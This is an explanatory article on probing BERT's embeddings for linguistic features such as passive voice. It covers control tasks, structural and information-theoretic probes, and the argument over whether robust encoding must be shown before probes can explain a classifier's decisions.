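# Are complex linguistic features robustly encoded in BERT's embeddings, and must this be shown before probes explain a classifier?

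## BERT, linguistic features and probes

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. It converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. With some extra training on labelled examples, it becomes a text classifier, which can sort reviews into positive and negative, or comments into toxic and harmless. People can't tell from the vectors why a text got its label, so researchers train small models, called probes, to predict linguistic features such as tense or passive voice from them. When a probe does well, researchers may use the feature to explain the classifier's output, for example by saying that a text got its label because it is in the passive. They disagree about how much evidence such an explanation needs, and in particular whether they must first show that BERT's vectors encode complex features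 robustly.

### From a sentence to vectors

BERT's tokenizer first splits a sentence, such as "The proposal that the committee buried was not written by the auditors," into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It adds a special classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator at the end. BERT initially represents each token as the sum of three learned vectors, which encode the token itself, its position, and which of two input texts it belongs to.

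A stack of layers then reworks these vectors. At each layer, an operation called self-attention computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from the other tokens on both sides. The result is a contextual embedding, so the vector for "buried" in this sentence differs from the vector for "buried" in a sentence about a dog and a bone. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and a larger one with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. If every word of the example stays whole, the sentence makes 15 tokens, including the full stop and the two special tokens. The smaller model then computes 15 vectors at each of its 12 layers, 180 in all, and anyone who asks what BERT encodes has to choose among them.

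BERT's weights come from pre-training on unlabelled text made up of 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In the main exercise, the training program picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the original tokens from their context. In the second, the model predicts from the CLS vector whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither exercise uses labels for subjects, passives or clauses. If the vectors encode such features, it is presumably because those features help the model predict the picked tokens.

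Fine-tuning turns the pre-trained model into a classifier. The CLS vector from the last layer, C, stands for the whole text. A new classification layer multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row of weights per label, and a softmax function turns the results into probabilities:

p = softmax(CWᵀ)

With two labels and 768 numbers in the CLS vector C, the classification layer adds 1,536 weights to BERT's 110 million. Fine-tuning on labelled texts then adjusts all of them. The vectors inside a fine-tuned classifier therefore differ from those of the original BERT, and a probe result for one model does not automatically hold for the other. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, which is one reason to average the token vectors when probing the original model.

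One can also keep BERT's weights fixed and train a separate model on its vectors. Devlin and colleagues tried this on the task of finding names in text. With vectors from the top four layers, the separate model reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 96.1, against 96.4 for full fine-tuning. With only the vectors that enter the first layer, it reached 91.0. The frozen vectors evidently contain a lot of information that another model can use, and probing depends on this.

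Large language models that answer prompts have not displaced BERT-type classifiers. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT and two close relatives with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. On sorting news by topic, the best BERT-type model scored 94.6 and the best prompted model 91.4. A million requests cost about $6 to $10 with the former and $276 to $1,272 with the latter. On film reviews, the prompted models were ahead by less than two points. Newer models have reduced the advantage of fine-tuned classifiers but not eliminated it. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026), a current decision model given only a prompt matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. Fine-tuning was still the most accurate option, although with 500 training labels a fine-tuned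 27-billion-parameter language model did better than the BERT-type encoders. Park, Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *UltraBERT* that low cost per text also keeps encoders in use for searching documents and filtering training data.

### Simple and complex features

A linguistic feature is a property of a word, sentence or text that linguists can label. A feature is simple if it can be labelled by counting or by looking at one word form, and complex if its label depends on relations among several words or on meaning in context. The example sentence contains many features of both kinds.

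| Feature | Label in the example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 12 words | Counting |
| Word identity | Contains "committee" | One word form |
| Dependency relation | "proposal" is the subject of "written" | A link between words seven places apart |
| Tree depth | 4 links, from "written" down to the "the" before "committee" | The whole parse tree |
| Voice of the main clause | Passive | "was" together with "written" |
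| Relative clause | "that the committee buried" | Its attachment to "proposal" |
| Negation scope | The main clause only | What "not" applies to |
| Metaphor | "buried" | Nobody dug a hole |

No single word is enough to determine the complex labels. "Was" occurs in the active "was writing" as well as the passive "was written". "That" opens a relative clause here, but in "the proposal that the committee resign" it introduces the content of the proposal. The "not" applies to the claim that the auditors wrote the proposal, not to the claim that the committee has buried it.

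A probing task can be easy even when its label describes a complex feature. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *What you can cram into a single vector*, which introduced ten probing tasks for sentence encoders that preceded BERT. Long sentences tend to have deep parse trees, so a probe could guess depth from an encoding that captured only length. The researchers sampled sentences to reduce this correlation, including, for example, one with 22 tokens and a depth of only 5, the shallowest class in their data. A classifier given only sentence length then scored 18.1% on tree depth, barely above the 17.9% from always choosing the most common answer.

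Tense was harder to isolate. The task was to name the tense of the main verb. No target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences, but a simple word-counting classifier still got 77.7% right, where guessing gets 50%. Most sentences stick to one tense, so a classifier can do well by relying on the other verbs, even if it can't find the main verb. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the majority tense of the whole sentence.

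Researchers have probed for many more features than these. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020), for instance, covers 68, from sentence length to syntactic properties.

### How a probe works

A probe g takes h(x), the embedding of a text x at some layer, and produces a guess ẑ = g(h(x)) of the feature's true value z. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the procedure in similar terms. For passive voice, it works as follows.

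1. Freeze the model. BERT's weights stay as they are, so training the probe cannot teach BERT anything new.
2. Extract the vectors. Run a set of sentences through the model and store h(x) for each. For a property of the whole sentence, h(x) may be the CLS vector or an average over tokens; for a dependency relation it has to include the vectors of both words.
3. Train the probe on labelled examples, that is, on pairs of an embedding and the label "passive" or "active".
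4. Score it on held-out sentences, which played no part in the training.

The commonest probes are linear. In the form that *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives, such a probe consists of a weight vector v and a single number b. It answers "passive" when

v · h(x) + b > 0

and "active" when the sum is below zero. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in the space of embeddings, with passive sentences on one side and active ones on the other, and v points straight across the boundary. Logistic regression, a usual way of finding v and b, squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function σ and then minimises

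L = − mean over passives of log σ(v · h(x) + b) − mean over actives of log(1 − σ(v · h(x) + b))

The loss L grows when the probe gives a passive sentence a low probability of being passive, or an active one a high probability.

A good probe score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. If 85% of the test sentences are active, a probe that always predicts "active" scores 85. Researchers have added stricter controls, some aimed at probes that merely memorise their training labels. Belinkov also criticises papers for treating good scores as a sign of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms.

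Probing studies usually report good scores. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer models, the family that includes BERT. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. Of the 147 studies in which they checked the outcome of probing, 85% reported that probes had recovered syntactic information. The reviewers say that some of this may be publication bias. Even if the rate is accurate, probes succeed so often that one more success is weak grounds for explaining a particular classifier.

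### From a probe's score to an explanation

Suppose an editor uses a fine-tuned BERT classifier that marks sentences as "hard to read" or "easy to read". It marks the example sentence as hard, with a probability of 0.91. A researcher then trains a probe to detect the passive voice from the classifier's vectors. The probe gets 95% of held-out sentences right and gives a probability of 0.97 that the example sentence's main clause is passive. The researcher concludes that the classifier marked the sentence as hard to read because it is in the passive voice.

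This probe-based explanation depends mostly on the causal claim made by the word "because". The sentence also has a relative clause and a negation, and any of these features could have raised the probability. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists probing among the methods for explaining models like BERT, but as a way to find out what information the hidden vectors contain. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a 2022 survey, treats probing as a source of global explanations, which describe a model in general, and cautions that probing does not clearly establish what role a property played in the original classifier's prediction.

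Some researchers add a second measurement to link concepts in the embeddings to a classifier's output. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) does this for a toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The method derives a direction in the embedding space from examples of a concept, then calculates whether the classifier's score for a given text would rise if the text's vector moved slightly in that direction. This links the direction to an individual output, but it links the concept to that output only if the direction represents the concept itself rather than something that usually occurs with it.

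The editor's explanation conflates three claims. The weakest is that passive voice is decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it better than suitable baselines do on held-out data similar to its training data. The 95% score is relevant only to this claim.

The classifier's vectors robustly encode passive voice only if a probe can still detect it when the wording, text source or training run changes but the voice does not, and if the probe's output changes when the voice does. Replacing "written" with "drafted" should leave the output as "passive". Rewriting the sentence as "The auditors did not write the proposal that the committee buried", which keeps the meaning and almost all the words, should change the output to "active". A probe that responds to the word "by", or to sentence length, could do well on the held-out sentences and fail these tests.

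A further claim is that the classifier uses passive voice, meaning that changing the feature's representation would change the output. To test this, the researcher would remove the feature from the vectors and see whether the 0.91 falls. The probe's score cannot settle the question because, as Belinkov explains, researchers train the probe separately from the original model and without reference to that model's task.

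Robust encoding of a feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for that feature to affect a classifier's output. A classifier might keep a robust encoding of passive voice from pre-training that has no effect on its output. Another might depend on an encoding that works on news articles but fails on chat messages. A feature could even affect the output in a form that a linear probe misses.

These distinctions have led to three views. The first is that well-controlled decoding is enough. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) spells out the strong form of this view, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it from the embeddings. The second is that robust encoding must be shown first, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the probe's output on the text in question tracks the feature or something that accompanies it. The third is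 that only the classifier's use of the feature matters. This is close to the philosopher Harding's criterion, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), that a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform its task.

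## The view that well-controlled decoding is enough

The last layer of a BERT classifier works much like a linear probe. Both weight the numbers in the CLS vector and add them up. If a probe can recover passive voice from the CLS vector, the classification layer could do it too, given suitable weights. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) quote Alain and Bengio, two early users of probes, who saw a deep network's task as producing a final representation that a linear classifier can easily use.

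Supporters therefore want a probe that predicts the feature accurately on held-out sentences and is too simple to have computed the feature itself. If a probe meets both conditions, they argue, BERT must have computed the feature, so passive voice, for example, can be used to explain the classifier's output. They can add that pre-training used no linguistic labels, so it would be a strange coincidence if a simple function could recover such features from unrelated vectors. They might also object that the demand for robustness has no clear stopping point, since there is always another rewording to try, whereas testing on held-out data is the usual way to validate classifiers.

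### Relations and trees in BERT's vectors

Much of the evidence for complex features comes from edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced. An edge probe receives the vectors of one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, for example that "proposal" is the subject of "written". It receives nothing from the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context has to come from those vectors.

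Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used eight edge-probing tasks to find out where in BERT each kind of information appears. They froze BERT and gave the probe a weighted mixture of all its layers:

h = γ · Σ s⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁾

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is a token's vector at layer l, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s⁽ˡ⁾ add up to 1. The weights are learned along with the rest of the probe, so a large weight marks a layer that is useful to the probe. As a second measure, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score.

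Both measures gave the same order, with parts of speech first, then phrases, dependency relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Traditional language-processing software performs its steps in a similar order. Individual sentences can depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled "toronto" as a place. At later layers, after the semantic-role probe identified it as the thing that got "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. The word is the same at every layer, so a memorised list of place names can't explain the change.

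In the same study, the biggest gains for many tasks came in the first seven of the larger model's 24 layers. The researchers attribute this to "heuristic shortcuts", meaning that shallow statistics are enough to guess many of the labels. At layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct. A high average score may therefore come mostly from examples that need no understanding of the sentence's structure.

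Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether word embeddings encode whole parse trees. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's introduction to the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away from "was".

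The structural probe is a single matrix B. It transforms the vectors so that the squared distance between two words comes as close as possible to their distance in the tree:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training looks for the B that minimises the following sum over all sentences in a parsed corpus, where d_T is the number of links between two words and |s| is the number of words in the sentence:

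Σ over sentences of (1/|s|²) · Σ over word pairs of | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

The researchers turned the predicted distances into a tree by connecting all the words of a sentence so that the total distance was as small as possible. They then calculated the share of true links that this tree contained, called the UUAS (unlabeled undirected attachment score). A second probe of the same kind predicted each word's depth from the squared length of its transformed vector, and they checked how often it correctly identified the top word of the tree. Some of their baselines used ELMo, an older language model that also computes contextual embeddings.

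| Vectors | UUAS | Top word found |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained network has mixed in context | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

This is probably the best single result for the decoding view. The probe did not learn to parse from just any vectors, since it reached only 59.8% with the untrained network. It also needed few dimensions, as accuracy stopped rising once B mapped the vectors to 64 or 128. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained network has ELMo's design, not BERT's. The scores are also averages over many links. At 82.5%, about two of the 11 links in the 12-word example about the proposal would be wrong, and someone explaining a classifier's output for that sentence would not know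 which ones.

Probes decode simple features about as well from newer models as from BERT. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT-base to language models with about 8 billion parameters, for word identity and inflection, such as plural or past tense. Depending on the layer, a linear probe predicted inflection with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.98 from BERT-base and 0.91 to 0.98 from Llama 3 8B. But a single word form is often enough to label inflection, so these results don't show that the newer models encode clause structure or voice equally well.

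### From encoded features to correct decisions

Edge probing and the structural probe deal with the original BERT, not with a classifier. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* comes closer to a probe-based explanation because it compares probe results with a classifier's successes and failures. The classifier reads an English sentence and predicts the writer's first language. The paper abbreviates this task, native language identification, as "NLI", which usually stands for natural language inference.

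The researchers first tested the original 12-layer BERT. At each layer, a linear regression predicted the value of each of their 68 features from the CLS vector, using 23,943 sentences with parse trees. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the predicted order of the sentences matches the true order. Many of the features vary with sentence length, so they also measured how strongly length alone correlates with each feature. BERT's average over all features and layers was 0.69, and the average for length was 0.38.

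BERT's margin over sentence length depends heavily on the kind of feature. BERT scored 0.68 and length 0.27 for parts of speech, 0.72 and 0.51 for the order of subject and object, and 0.78 and 0.70 for tree structure, which includes tree depth. Tree structure is among the most complex feature groups and has one of the highest probe scores, but sentence length accounts for most of that score.

They then fine-tuned ten classifiers on essays from an English test for learners. Each classifier had to distinguish Italian writers from writers with one other first language, with 1,200 essays on each side. They used half of the material for training and development and half for testing. The share of sentences labelled correctly ranged from 70.0% (Spanish against Italian) to 85.7% (Korean against Italian), compared with 51% to 59% for always choosing the more common language.

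Probing scores were lower after fine-tuning, especially in the last layers, and fell most for the languages most similar to Italian. In the last layer, ρ for tree depth fell by 0.014 in the Korean classifier and by 0.056 in the Spanish one, where ρ for the share of third-person singular present verbs fell by 0.17. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning adds task-specific information at the expense of general linguistic information. Scores for verb tense fell in all ten classifiers, possibly because everyone had answered the same essay questions in similar tenses, which made tense a poor clue to the writer's language. The researchers take scores that hardly changed, as with Korean, as a sign that the features were still useful. Those scores may also have been stable because an easier task required smaller changes to BERT's weights.

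The last experiment connects the probes to the classifiers' decisions. The researchers divided the sentences into those a classifier had labelled correctly and those it had mislabelled, and compared the probes' errors on the two groups. The errors differed significantly for well over half of the features, and for most of these features they were smaller on the correctly labelled sentences. The researchers conclude that the more linguistic information BERT stores about a sentence, the more likely it is to classify that sentence correctly.

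If that is right, decodable features are related to how the classifier works, as supporters of this view would expect. Sentence length is the obvious rival explanation, since the correctly labelled sentences were three to nine tokens longer on average. The researchers ruled it out because predictions of the features from length alone were slightly better on the misclassified sentences (for Arabic, a ρ of 0.248 against 0.226). This check is probably not enough. Many of the features are proportions, such as the share of nouns, and proportions vary less in long sentences than in short ones. That alone will tend to make a probe's squared error smaller on long sentences, and a check based on rank correlation would not reveal this effect.

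Oddly, the link was stronger with vectors from the original BERT than with vectors from the fine-tuned classifiers, even though the classifiers no longer compute the original vectors. This suggests that some sentences are easier than others for both probe and classifier. The link doesn't identify a feature that led to a particular decision, which the editor in the earlier example wanted to know.

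### Checking what the probe learns by itself

A probe can score well by memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it receives the vector for "walk", regardless of the word's role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using control tasks to measure this. A control task uses the same words and set of labels as the real task, but gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs.

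Suppose the random draw makes "walk" an adverb. It then counts as an adverb in "They walk home" and in "The walk was long". Nothing about English makes this so, and a probe can get it right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Now take two probes and 100 test tokens. Probe A labels 95 correctly on the real task and 60 on the control task. Probe B labels 96 and 91 correctly. Hewitt and Liang's measure, selectivity, is the difference:

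selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Probe A has a selectivity of 95 − 60 = 35, and probe B has a selectivity of 96 − 91 = 5. Probe B is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the vectors, because the probe can memorise an arbitrary label for almost any word.

Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in ELMo's vectors. They tested linear probes and small neural networks with a hidden layer on naming a word's part of speech and on finding its head (the word it depends on in the parse tree). In the control task for heads, each word had one fixed target, which was either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

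| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head | Bilinear (linear in each of two words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head | 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective. For heads, the more complex feature, the large network learned an arbitrary rule slightly better than it learned syntax.

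The large network also tended to mislabel "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected signs of plurality and of being a name separately, then combined them. If so, the distinction came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Higher selectivity at a later layer doesn't mean that the layer encodes inflection better. Li and Subramani report that in BERT-base, selectivity for inflection rises from 0.35 at the start of the model to 0.61 at the end, while accuracy on the real task rises only from 0.93 to 0.95. Almost all of the increase in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy drops from 0.59 to 0.34 as the identity of the word becomes harder to recover.

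*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a more serious conflict between measures. A probe that prompts the language model scored 74.5% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. The paper also questions the assumption behind control tasks that random labels cannot depend on anything in the vectors. The vectors identify words, and the random labels depend on those words.

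A more basic problem with the editor's example is that, as Belinkov points out, control tasks suit features of words and it is less clear how to apply them to features of sentences. The word "walk" recurs, so a probe can memorise a random label for it and reproduce that label on test data. Whole sentences rarely recur, so a probe that memorised a random label for each one would have almost nothing to reproduce. Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

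### Information and ease of extraction

Control tasks rest on a distinction between a probe that finds a feature in the vectors and one that learns the feature for itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject that distinction. In their account, probing estimates mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the feature. With H for uncertainty, and z and h(x) for the feature and the vectors as before, this is

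I(z; h(x)) = H(z) − H(z | h(x))

Nobody can compute H(z | h(x)) directly, but a probe's average loss on held-out data gives an upper bound on it. A better probe gives a closer bound, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can get, however complex.

This leads to an awkward result. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence and nothing else, and processing cannot add information, so I(z; h(x)) can't be greater than I(z; x). Suppose also that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is very likely given how many different vectors are possible. Then one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, and no information has been lost either:

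I(z; h(x)) = I(z; x)

BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about passive voice as the sentence does. If a linguist can label the sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can label its vectors, and we know this before running any experiment. The same is true of an encrypted copy of the sentence, and few people would say that the encrypted copy represents passive voice. Hewitt and Liang made a similar point about powerful probes, which is why they wanted to limit their power.

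Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much context contributes by comparing BERT with a control that keeps only the identity of each word. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate of information than the control in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, BERT's estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

The natural reply is that probes should measure how easily a feature can be extracted, rather than whether the vectors contain the information. A classifier has a fixed number of layers and limited training data, so it can't decode everything that its vectors determine. A restricted probe measures ease of extraction, though Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that the field needs a more formal definition of ease. The reply is most convincing for the CLS vector in the last layer, because the classification layer that reads it is about as simple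 as a linear probe. It is weaker at earlier layers, where the rest of BERT can perform operations that a linear probe can't, so the probe might miss a feature that later layers use.

Voita and Titov offered one definition of ease in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine that two people both have the vectors, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, the sender divides the data into S blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. The total length is

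L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(zᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁), summed from i = 1 to S − 1

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one.

For example, 1,000 sentences, each active or passive, might be split into blocks of 100, 200 and 700. The labels in the first block take 100 bits to encode. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 throughout the second block and 0.95 throughout the third, those blocks take about 64 and 52 bits, for a total of 216. With vectors from another model, the probe might reach only 0.6 in the second block but still reach 0.95 in the third, for a total of about 299 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the first set of vectors made the feature easier to learn. Voita and Titov found that this measure, unlike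 selectivity, did not require them to tune the probe first.

*Pareto Probing* treats accuracy and simplicity as two separate goals. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The researchers train many probes on each kind of vector, plot the optimal ones, and measure the area under the curve. Vectors therefore score well if simple probes are accurate on them. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise training data with shuffled labels.

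On parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, multilingual BERT did worse at every level of complexity than fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, and worse than vectors that only identify the word. A lookup table built from the training labels got 86% of English parts of speech and 68% of dependency labels right. The researchers conclude that these usual probing tasks are too easy to show what BERT's vectors contain.

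Full parsing separated BERT from fastText much more clearly. BERT scored 0.57 to fastText's 0.40 in English and 0.51 to 0.38 in Finnish, but was slightly behind in Marathi, at 0.25 to 0.27. These results, from a task that depends on the whole sentence, are good evidence that BERT makes syntax easier to extract than fixed word vectors do, at least in some languages. How much easier depends on the chosen measure of complexity, as the researchers acknowledge.

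### What a good score leaves open

None of these measures shows whether the classifier uses the feature. The design of the classification layer shows only that the layer *could* use whatever a linear probe can read. Tenney and colleagues say of their own results that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used", and recommend combining probes with studies of the model's behaviour.

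The scores also come from test data that resembles the training data. Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probe on separate parts of the same collection of parsed newspaper text, and Li and Subramani split a single corpus for each language. Belinkov noted in 2021 that researchers had hardly studied how the size and make-up of a probing dataset affect the results.

A cue that accompanies a linguistic feature in the training data will usually accompany it in the test data too. Suppose 90% of the passive sentences in a balanced corpus contain the word "by", and only 10% of the active sentences do. A probe that detects only "by" would be right 90% of the time on held-out sentences, but it would label "The proposal was rejected" as active because that sentence has no "by".

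The controls would not catch this probe. Control tasks penalise probes that memorise arbitrary labels, which this one doesn't do. Description length and Pareto probing would even favour it, since a very simple probe can easily read a single common word from the vectors. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same doubt about structural probes, which may respond to abstract syntax or to statistical regularities that go with it. Researchers have used sentences made of nonsense words to tell the two apart.

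## The view that robustness must be shown first

A probe that detects only the word "by" can pass the usual checks on held-out sentences, so some researchers want evidence of robustness before they accept a probe-based explanation. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, argue that accuracy does not measure how robustly a model represents complex linguistic structures. They ask what information an embedding robustly captures from a sentence, which is harder to show than whether a probe can find that information in the embedding.

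In the editor's example, a classifier marked a sentence as hard to read, supposedly because the sentence is in the passive. The case for showing robustness first has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The explanation lets the probe's output stand for passive voice. When the probe outputs "passive", the researcher concludes that the classifier's vectors encode a passive.
2. The output can stand for the voice only where it tracks the voice, that is, where it depends on the voice and not on something that happens to accompany it.
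3. The researcher checked the probe on one labelled sample, such as sentences from news reports, and perhaps on vectors from the original BERT.
4. The decision concerns a different text, such as an email, and comes from a fine-tuned classifier with different vectors.
5. A probe can do well on the labelled sample without tracking the voice in other texts or other vectors.
6. Therefore, before using the probe to explain the decision, the researcher must show that its output still tracks the voice under these changes.

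The case for premise 1 is that the explanation is about the classifier as well as the sentence. The editor can see without a probe that a sentence is passive, but the explanation also implies that some pattern in the vectors corresponds to the passive, and the probe is the only evidence for that. If the pattern actually corresponds to the word "was", the explanation is based on the wrong feature, even when the sentence is passive.

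Harding gives a similar example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A BERT classifier trained to judge grammar rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. Harding argues that to evaluate this explanation, we need to know what it means for BERT to represent parts of speech across a range of inputs, and to misrepresent them in this one. A probe that outputs "verb" for "waltzes" would seem to confirm the explanation, but if nobody has checked the probe on similar sentences, the error could just as well be in the probe.

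Premise 5 is the one that needs evidence. *Probing the Probes* reports that probes for image models deliberately built to exploit correlated cues were almost as accurate as ordinary probes. Palikhe and colleagues describe the same worry about probes for BERT-type models. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), probes for four types of clause did no better than chance at BERT's first layer but exceeded 90% at every later one. The paper concludes that BERT forms a "stable latent representation" of the clause type, but consistent scores across layers don't show that the probes would do as well on other kinds of text.

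### A probe that detects only "be"

The numbers in this example are invented. A probe for the passive has learned to detect only forms of "be", such as "was" and "are". It outputs "passive" if a sentence contains one and "active" if not. A researcher tests it on 500 passive and 500 active sentences from news reports, then on 500 of each from a workplace chat. People in the chat tend to drop "be" from passives ("Draft rejected again") and to use it in actives ("We are rewriting the proposal tonight").

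| | News reports | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|
| Passives with a form of "be" | 475 of 500 (95%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Actives with a form of "be" | 50 of 500 (10%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Correct outputs | 475 + 450 = 925 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 20% |
| Real passives among the "passive" outputs | 475 of 525 (90%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Suppose the researcher stops after the news reports and uses the probe to explain how the classifier handles the chat. The classifier marks "We are rewriting the proposal tonight" as hard to read, the probe labels it passive, and the researcher reports that the classifier flagged it because it is passive. That explanation is wrong because the message is active, and it would be wrong for four in five of the messages the probe labels passive. The probe also misses the passive in "Draft rejected again", so the researcher would rule it out as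 a reason for flagging that message, even though it might have mattered.

An experiment on the classifier might not reveal the mistake. If the classifier responds to forms of "be", removing the probe's direction from the vectors will change its output, and the researcher may take this as proof that the classifier uses the passive.

### Why complex features are at greater risk

Every sentence has a length, and length is easy to label correctly. Complex features tend to be rarer. They come with more correlated cues, and their labels often come from software that makes mistakes.

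*The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition* reports that full passives, which include a "by" phrase, make up only 0.005% of sentences in American speech to children, and truncated passives 0.1%. That is about ten passives in 10,000 sentences. To get enough examples, researchers often use balanced samples, which can make a probe's output look more trustworthy than it is. If a probe gets 95% of passives and 95% of actives right, 95% of its "passive" outputs are correct in a balanced sample. In the 10,000 sentences, it would find nine or ten passives and mislabel about 500 actives, so only 2% of its "passive" outputs would be correct.

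Few people will run a readability classifier on speech to children, and passives are more common in most written texts. *Nominalization and Alternations in Biomedical Language* (Cohen, Palmer and Hunter, 2008) found that verbs in biomedical abstracts quite commonly vary in form, as in "FSH stimulates follicular development" and "follicular development is stimulated by FSH". But the frequency of the passive differs between kinds of text, so the same probe output can be good evidence in one and poor evidence in another.

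Correlated cues are a problem because no single word form marks a complex feature, but many word forms tend to occur with it. *The textual characteristics of traditional and Open Access scientific journals are similar* describes a study that counted passives by searching for the strings "ed by", "en by" and "ound by", which the researchers acknowledge clearly underestimates the number. In speech to children, where truncated passives (those without a "by" phrase) outnumber full ones by twenty to one, this search would miss about 95% of passives. The researchers knew which cue they were using, but someone who trains a probe usually doesn't know which cue the probe uses.

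Even features of a whole parse tree can be partly predictable from individual words. Conneau and colleagues designed a task that requires identifying the sequence of top-level phrases in a sentence, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A classifier that received only the average of the sentence's word vectors, and so had no information about word order, got 68.1% right, compared with 5% for always choosing the same answer. Some words are cues to sentence structure. Direct questions, for example, contain words like "how" and often an auxiliary verb. Topic can also be a cue, for instance if most of the passives in a sample come from scientific abstracts and most of the actives from novels.

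Labelling complex features by hand is slow, so researchers often use an automatic parser. Conneau and colleagues checked 200 test sentences per task and found that the parser's labels were correct for 84% of them on tree depth and 88% on the number of the subject (singular or plural). One of their models, trained to reproduce the same parser's trees, agreed with 95.1% of the subject-number labels, so it must have learned some of the parser's mistakes. A probe can also learn these mistakes, which raises its score.

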